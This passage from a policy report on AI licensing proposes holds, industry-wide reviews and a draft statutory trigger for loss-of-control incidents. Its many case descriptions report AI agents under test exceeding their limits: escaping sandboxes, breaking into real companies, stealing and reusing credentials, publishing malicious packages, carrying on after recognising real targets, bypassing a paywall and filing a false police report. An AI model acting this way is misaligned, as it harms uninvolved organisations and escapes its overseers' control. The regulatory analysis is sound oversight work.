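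These steps would still have been too slow in July 2026. Suppose OpenAI had reported the administrator-level compromise on July 6, the day after its responders found it. With a day for screening and three more for travel, inspectors might have arrived on July 10. OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were running commands at Hugging Face by July 11. The license would need a short automatic hold, much like the commitments that kept Davis-Besse shut:

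After a model escapes its boundary, the licensee may not resume the affected runs, or others that rely on the same safeguard, until inspectors confirm that the safeguard works. The runs may also resume if the authority has not answered within ten days of the report.

The hold would have kept the evaluations off until July 16 unless inspectors cleared them sooner, but it might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's engineers thought they had tightened access on July 5, and the agents found another way out within three days. Inspectors could have made the same mistake. They would have been less likely to if they had tested the repaired environment with the research model itself, under close watch and with the outside connection physically unplugged.

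## Reviewing other licensees after one developer's incident

An automatic hold in July 2026 would have stopped only OpenAI's runs. By then, models from at least two other developers had broken into real companies during tests, apparently without the developers' knowledge. A license rule that covers only the developer that reported an incident would not have applied to the other developers.

An industry-wide review examines all licensees because of an incident at one of them. It makes sense if the incident is evidence about the other licensees, which depends on what they have in common.

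### When one incident is evidence about other developers

One developer's incident is the strongest evidence about other licensees when they share a supplier. If an outside company tests five developers' models on one badly configured network, a fault that one developer discovers probably affects the rest. A weakness in a shared tool has much the same effect. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and any other developer running the same software would have had the same flaw.

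A shared testing practice, such as running models without their usual safeguards, links developers more loosely. If one developer's test environment fails, others that use the practice have a reason to check theirs, even if they built them differently.

Similar training is probably the weakest reason to review other licensees, because similarly trained models can behave differently in the same situation. An authority could still ask about training if, say, several developers had trained their models to persist when blocked.

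Some failures are evidence about only one company. OpenAI's failure to pass on warnings about the agents' message board, for example, is a reason to examine OpenAI but not Google.

### Four developers and one outside tester

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by July 24 had identified three incidents involving six runs.

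All three involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests frontier models for several developers. Claude had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a simulated network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. It recognized that the system was real and carried on.
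- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them, a security company's scanner, to go further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

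Three other developers then confirmed cases involving Irregular. The OpenAI case in the table is separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

| Developer | What its models did | How the public found out | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organizations | Anthropic published its review on July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest case, in April |
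| OpenAI | Exploited a real website and used credentials found there | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, and OpenAI published on August 4 | Two to three months, if the test was in May |
| Meta | Exploited a flaw in an outside service | The Information reported it, and Meta confirmed it by August 7 | Two to three months, if the test was in May |
| Google | Entered the systems of three companies | The Wall Street Journal reported it, and Google confirmed it on September 18 | About four months |

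The May date for OpenAI and Meta is uncertain. It comes from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which dates all the incidents to May, although Anthropic dates its earliest incident to April. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1. Google's Gemini guessed one password and found other credentials in public online repositories, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

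Irregular told Google about the problem in late July. Google did not think it needed to announce it, because Gemini had stopped on its own in each case and the company believed its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026)). Stopping on its own is a reasonable point in Gemini's favor, but the model did so only after it had entered three companies' systems.

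Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the disclosures all concern one issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared root cause does not make several break-ins a single incident, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

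The licensing authority should use the shared cause to decide whom to question, but it should count each break-in separately against the developer whose model carried it out. Hiring a tester doesn't excuse the developer. Anthropic accepts that either company could have checked the internet connections beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly.

A separate test showed that the problem was not limited to one developer. On July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AISI began a cyber evaluation in which it deliberately allowed live internet access. Some of the agents went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. AISI detected this on July 28 and stopped the tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token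 that the other developer's agent had left in public. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) identifies Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a model involved in the AISI incidents.

### How authorities responded

The European Commission sent its requests for information in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Reports differ on how many companies had to answer safety questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes requests to more than 30 companies about safety, security and training. But Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright, and that some of the most advanced developers received safety questions. Euractiv's account seems more reliable because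 Euractiv interviewed Commissioner Virkkunen.

Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. The safety questions were useful, but as she described them, none was about whether a model under test had reached someone else's computers, the issue that the summer's incidents raised most directly. The Commission was still reviewing the replies on October 11, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

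The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry may not have been a response to the July attack, because Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a report that it had been underway for months. In October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who said demands to other companies would follow.

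State attorneys general at first focused only on OpenAI. In August, 15 of them asked it to preserve its records and stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). By September, California was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap. That month, 26 attorneys general sent Congress a letter that urged it to regulate the industry and also mentioned the incidents at Anthropic and Meta (ABC Color, *Veinticinco estados de EE.UU. instan al Congreso a regular la IA*, 2026). In November, Arizona opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI, according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026).

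These inquiries focused on developers that had already disclosed something. No published account credits the inquiries with discovering Meta's or Google's case, both of which became public through journalists. On August 7, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected, although it had already notified Google. An authority with the power to require an answer from Irregular could have had all four names six weeks before the public did.

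### What the NRC asked of every reactor after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The NRC had no authority over the plant, but it treated the accident as evidence about the roughly 100 reactors it licensed.

| Date | What the NRC did |
|---|---|
| March 18, 2011 | Sent all US plants a notice describing the accident |
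| March 23, 2011 | Told its inspectors to check every plant's readiness for similar events, which they did by the end of April |
| May 11, 2011 | Required written answers on emergency equipment and procedures within 30 and 60 days |
| July 2011 | Published a task force's recommendations |
| March 12, 2012 | Issued three orders and a demand for information under section 50.54(f) |

In its 2012 demand, the NRC asked operators to walk through their plants looking for weaknesses in earthquake and flood protection, recalculate both hazards with current methods, and assess whether they had enough staff and working communications for an accident at several reactors at once. The walk-throughs took months. The NRC gave operators up to three years for the flood calculations, and some follow-up earthquake studies took until about 2019.

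Two of the orders applied to every operating reactor. One required a way to keep fuel cool during a long loss of power, and the other required better instruments for measuring the water level in spent fuel pools. Most plants had until the end of 2016 to comply. The third order required reliable containment vents only at the 31 reactors with containment designs like or closely related to those at Fukushima. The NRC therefore addressed the general hazard at every reactor and limited the design-specific order to those with similar designs.

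The year between the accident and the orders was defensible because the task force had found that US plants could keep running without imminent risk. An AI authority could not wait that long, because AISI's agents left their test boundary within a week of OpenAI's disclosure.

### The 737 MAX grounding

Aviation authorities can act against a design regardless of who operates it. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Faulty data from one sensor had caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. It let the planes keep flying, although it estimated in a December analysis that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software.

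On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, European regulators on March 12, and the FAA on March 13. The FAA cited evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that the flight was similar to one that ended in an earlier 737 MAX crash. The grounding covered every airline that flew the plane, including those with excellent safety records. It lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing many billions of dollars.

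The FAA made a serious mistake by doing too little after the first crash. But many people would have thought it excessive to ground the planes then, because only one had crashed and the airline's maintenance was also in question.

Frontier models have less in common than aircraft of one type, because each developer trains its own. In 2026, the closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft type would have been a ban on using Irregular's test environment until someone had confirmed it was sealed. That would have been much less disruptive than stopping every frontier model.

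### A procedure in four steps

An AI authority could expand its response in stages, with a stricter test at each one.

| Step | Test | Cost if the other developers are sound | Cost of skipping it if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to all licensees | One confirmed incident whose cause could exist elsewhere | A few hours of staff time, and fatigue if alerts are frequent | Developers keep running the same unsafe test |
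| Written questions | A named link, such as a supplier, tool, testing practice or training method | Days of searching logs | Past break-ins stay hidden, and victims cannot protect themselves |
| Inspection of a sample | A second licensee reports the same fault, or answers are missing or contradictory | Weeks of disruption at a few developers | The authority relies on answers that may be wrong |
| Common conditions | Inspectors confirm the fault at two or more licensees, or one confirmed fault in a shared supplier or tool exposes others to serious harm | Delayed tests and releases across the industry | Another developer has the same incident, perhaps with worse results |

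The authority should send the alert within two days and keep it confidential if it describes an unrepaired software flaw. Its written questions should cover only which runs could have reached the internet, which did, and what the model did there. Ten days seems a fair deadline for answers, since Anthropic found its three incidents in two days. A senior executive should sign the answers, and a false answer should itself be grounds for a license review.

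The tests get stricter because the steps get more expensive. Let p be the chance that a licensee has the fault, B the harm that the step would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the step. The step is worthwhile when

> p × B > C, or p > C / B.

Suppose the harm is $50 million. Questions that cost a licensee $200,000 are worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.4%. A $2 million inspection needs a chance above 4%, and a month's halt costing $20 million needs one above 40%. These figures are illustrative, and the steps would not all prevent the same amount of harm, but the costs differ so much that applying one standard to every step would be a mistake.

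If four of 12 licensees had a fault and inspectors visited three at random, they would miss all four about 25% of the time. Inspectors should therefore visit the licensees with the closest links or the weakest answers, and add at least one at random to check answers that look good.

Reading a random sample of test runs would work even less well. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a break-in, so an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have about a 4% chance of finding any of them. The inspector would do better to search the network records for outside connections first and read only the runs that made one.

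The authority also needs information from the tester, which would not hold a license. A condition in each developer's license could deal with this:

> A licensee may use an outside tester only if the tester agrees to tell the authority, within three days of finding a fault in its tests, which licensees' models the fault affected.

A condition imposed on all licensees should last only as long as the fault. For example, the authority could bar all licensees from using one tester's environment until an inspector had tried and failed to reach the internet from inside it. A long ban might lead developers to release models without outside testing.

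### Should sound developers pay for a rival's failure?

A developer that has spent heavily on secure test environments could reasonably object to an industry-wide review. It would lose staff time and perhaps have to delay a release because a competitor was careless, and the careless competitor would suffer no more than anyone else. If this happened often, developers would have less reason to spend money on being safer than their competitors.

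Nobody knows which developers are sound until someone asks. Before July 23, Anthropic could have said in good faith that its cyber tests had no internet access, as it told Claude in its instructions. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration. A developer's confidence in its safeguards is therefore weak evidence that they work, particularly if it has never searched its logs for failures.

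This reply supports questioning other developers more than it supports restricting them. Once a developer has shown that it doesn't use the faulty supplier or that its records contain no unexplained connections, the authority has much less reason to inspect it and almost none to restrict its work. The authority should exempt it from the common conditions within a few days. Developers that already keep good records would answer quickly, so sound practice would still save them money.

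The authority could also make whoever caused the cost pay part of it. Boeing compensated many of the airlines that couldn't fly the 737 MAX. A license could similarly require a developer at fault to pay for inspections of other licensees, up to a limit, and to specify in its contracts with testers who pays when the testers are at fault. Without a limit, a developer might expect to pay for inspections at a dozen rivals, which would give it another reason not to report an incident.

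## Testing a draft definition against real incidents

Clauses that look sensible separately can conflict when combined in one statute. The draft below combines the choices about harm, safeguards, near misses, causation and deadlines. It is an illustration, not a recommendation, and every number in it is a placeholder.

### An illustrative trigger in three tiers

> Section 1. Terms
>
> (a) A run's boundary is the set of networks, computers and accounts that the licensee recorded, before the run began, as ones the model may use.
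>
> (b) A loss of control occurs when a frontier model acts outside its boundary, or outside other limits the licensee set, in a way the licensee did not direct or could not promptly stop. What a model does inside the boundary of a test does not count, unless it disables or deceives the licensee's real monitoring.
>
> (c) A listed harm is a death, an injury that requires a hospital stay, or damage of more than $10 million, including what victims spend on investigation and repairs.
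>
> (d) These sections cover models in training, under test, in internal use and on sale, including models that the licensee does not plan to release.
>
> Section 2. Events that open a review at once
>
> The authority must open a review on the day it receives credible evidence that
>
> (a) an unauthorized person or model copied a frontier model's weights out of secure storage;
>
> (b) during a loss of control, a model gained unauthorized access to someone else's computer system, account or data;
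>
> (c) a frontier model materially contributed to a listed harm; or
>
> (d) the licensee kept a dangerous test finding from the authority for more than 10 days, or used or released the model without taking the steps its license requires after such a finding.
>
> Section 3. Events that the authority grades first
>
> The authority must inspect and grade an event if
>
> (a) a model in training or under test could reach something outside its boundary for more than one hour;
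>
> (b) for more than 24 hours, the licensee's monitoring could not have detected a loss of control or alerted someone able to stop it; or
>
> (c) a user broke into someone else's computer system with substantial help from a frontier model.
>
> The grade is 1 if at least two tested and independent safeguards still stood between the event and a listed harm, 2 if one did, and 3 if none did. A safeguard that failed through no fault of the licensee counts as still standing. One grade of 3, or three grades of 2 within 12 months, opens a review.
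>
> Section 4. Events that the licensee logs
>
> The licensee must log every other loss of control, and every alert whose cause its staff have not established within seven days, and send the log to the authority each month. Ten entries within six months that involve the same model or the same safeguard open a review.
>
> Section 5. Deadlines and joint reviews
>
> The licensee must report an event under section 2 or 3 within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when any employee or contractor learns of the event, or when the license required a check of that run's logs, whichever comes first. The authority may consider events with a shared cause in one review.

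The most debatable choice is probably section 3(c), which puts break-ins by customers in the second tier. Criminals will misuse any widely sold model, and if every successful break-in triggered a license review, a hostile user could put a developer's license in question at will. The authority should still find out whether the developer made the misuse easy.

### Six cases under four definitions

The draft's closest rival in Congress is Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, and to report each "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The term covers

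- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which means that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

All four must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, though Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends.

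The table treats each definition as a review trigger, although none of the three existing texts is one. It also assumes that each text applied at the time of each incident. GTG-1002, for example, happened before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Where the text doesn't settle a case, the table gives the word or phrase that leaves it open.

| Case | Illustrative draft | SB 53 | EU definition with its Code | AI Kill Switch Act |
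|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack: agents under test broke into another company | Review at once, 2(b) | No, according to the state | Unclear: "serious incident" | Unclear: "outside" |
| Medicare portal: a model with a research question broke into a government website | Review at once, 2(b) | No | Unclear: "serious incident" | Unclear: "structured testing" |
| September 20: an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot | Graded, 3(a). Review unclear: "tested" | No, unless the agent used "deceptive techniques" | Probably not, unless the escape was a "serious" breach | Unclear: "such technology" |
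| Anthropic's three breaches: models under test entered real companies' systems | Review at once, 2(b), for each breach | No | Unclear: "serious incident" | Unclear: "outside" |
| GTG-1002: spies used Claude to break into organizations | Graded, 3(c). Review unclear: "fault" | No | Unclear: "leads to" | Unclear: "or" |
| Invented theft: a thief copies a model's weights, with no known harm yet | Review at once, 2(a) | No, until someone dies or is injured | Unclear: "serious incident" | No |

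Most entries in the EU column depend on whether the Code covers breaches that lead to no harm listed in the Act, and that question is unsettled. The entry for GTG-1002 also depends on whether Claude's help was a but-for cause.

It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing applies to the OpenAI attack. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but they broke into Hugging Face's servers, so a lawyer could argue either that the attack was part of the test or that it occurred outside it. Under the Act, red-teaming needs a controlled environment, and OpenAI's plainly wasn't one. But the Act doesn't define "other structured testing", which could still cover ExploitGym. The sponsors cited the attack when they introduced the bill and said the bill was meant to address it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.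 If the exclusion applies, the bill doesn't cover that attack, and the government couldn't order an emergency shutdown in response, because it must first determine that a covered incident has occurred.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Act covers a company only if it makes "such technology" available to third parties. Broadband Breakfast takes this to mean that the Act covers only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude the research models behind the Hugging Face attack and the September escape. The phrase could also mean large AI systems in general, in which case a company that sells one of them is covered for all of them.

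Under the second reading, the Act could oddly cover the September escape, in which an agent spent two hours in contact with a chatbot, yet exclude the attack on Hugging Face. The escape happened in a training run, and the Act excludes testing but not training.

Whether GTG-1002 counts as a loss of control depends on how the "or" in the definition is read. The spies who operated Claude intended the break-ins, but Anthropic did not. The incident meets the definition if the goal only has to be unintended by the developer, but not if it has to be unintended by the operator as well.

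### Where each definition goes wrong

The most serious omission is the theft, which neither American text covers. The AI Kill Switch Act lists a model gaining access to its own weights without permission, but not a person stealing them. A drafter thinking only of escaped agents could easily make the same mistake.

The AI Kill Switch Act would also be the most likely of the four to trigger a license review over something minor. Its concealment category has no minimum severity, so it would cover a case where a model on sale hid one failed calculation from its monitor. That may be tolerable for the bill's purpose, since the government's order must be proportionate to the incident, but it would be a poor reason to review a license.

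The draft has similar errors. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that an OpenAI model used an exposed key without permission while answering a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. Section 2(b) would open a license review over this. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI developers, alleges that an agent got around a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data. The draft would open a review over that incident too.

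The same complaint alleges that an agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the agent used a tip line open to everyone, it gained no unauthorized access, and the draft would require only a log entry. The draft would therefore treat a bypassed paywall as more serious than a false police report.

A legislator could amend section 2(b) to cover only access in which the model read private records, changed something, or stayed for more than an hour, and send other cases of access to be graded. The legislator could also extend section 3 to cover false reports made to police, courts and emergency services. These changes would not alter the result for the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare portal or at least two of Anthropic's three breaches. The result for the third breach is less certain, because that model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

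Some errors would appear only after developers had adapted to the rule. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies may do what a mandatory standard requires and then stop, instead of competing on safety. The draft is open to this criticism because a developer could design its systems to close every gap in 55 minutes and never try to close them in five. The monthly log would show these 55-minute gaps only if a model had used them, so it should probably include unused gaps too.

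### How many reviews 80 incidents would open

Because California says OpenAI has not supplied the details needed to assess the 80 or more losses of control, any estimate of workload depends on assumptions. These are the ones used here:

- All 80 events fall within one year, and none involves stolen weights or a listed harm.
- Twelve were break-ins or attempts. This follows Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, who describe "a dozen or so incidents" in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organizations, among other misconduct. Eight attempts succeeded and four failed.
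- The four failures get a grade of 3, because only the targets' own defenses stopped the model.
- Another 20 events were escapes of more than an hour with no attempted break-in. Two get a grade of 3, nine a grade of 2, and nine a grade of 1.
- The remaining 48 are minor. They all involve the same safeguard and are spread evenly over the year, and the count restarts after each review.

Only the total of 80 and the dozen come from a source. The table compares the draft's thresholds with lower ones.

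| Tier | Draft threshold | Reviews | Lower threshold | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review at once | The model gets into an outside system | 8 | The model gets in or tries to | 12 |
| Graded first | One grade of 3, or three grades of 2 | 4 + 2 + 9/3 = 9 | One grade of 2 or 3 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Logged | Ten entries | 4 | Three entries | 16 |
| Total | | 21 | | 39 |

If each review took 90 days, this one developer would have about five under way at any time under the draft (21 × 90/365), about ten under the lower thresholds, and about 20 if every loss of control opened its own review. The draft is much better than the last of these, but an authority with a dozen licensees still could not run five serious reviews of each at once.

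Section 5 matters because if the events behind the 21 reviews had six causes between them, the authority could hold six joint reviews instead of 21. The table also shows that two-thirds of the extra reviews under the lower thresholds come from the logged tier, which contains the least serious events. Raising the limit there first would save the most work and probably lose the least information, since the authority would still get the log.

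The true numbers could be far higher. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and its review of about 50 petabytes of data will take months. If agents gained unauthorized access to even a third of those organizations, the first tier alone would trigger more than 30 reviews before any were combined. The nonprofits' complaint refers to reports that several developers were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events. However, the 80 may cover more than a year.

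### A drafter's checklist

1. Undefined harm. The sign is that two careful readers apply the definition to the same incident and get different answers. "Serious harm to property" fails this test for the Hugging Face attack, because it is unclear whether servers that the owner had to rebuild are enough. A dollar figure, a rule on whose losses count and a few worked examples would resolve most such disputes.

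2. A testing exemption that swallows the rule. The sign is an exemption that depends on why the developer ran the model, not on what the model reached. KQED describes a researcher who challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found its own way to the wider internet. An exemption based on purpose could excuse both acts, although the researcher had asked only for the first.

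3. A clock that never starts. The sign is a deadline that runs from the licensee's own discovery or decision, with no duty to look. The AI Kill Switch Act has this fault, because its 15 days begin when the company "becomes aware" of an incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

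4. Thresholds set by the licensee. The sign is that the important number or term appears in a company document and not in the statute or the license. SB 53 makes large developers follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes it complied, according to Fortune. An authority will struggle to settle such a dispute if one side wrote the rule and can explain what it meant.

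5. No route from report to review. The sign is a list of things the authority does with a report, none of which is a decision about the developer. SB 53's reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but it doesn't require anyone to decide what should happen to the developer. A drafter can check for this fault by following one invented report from the inbox to the hearing, and writing down who has to act at each step and by what date.
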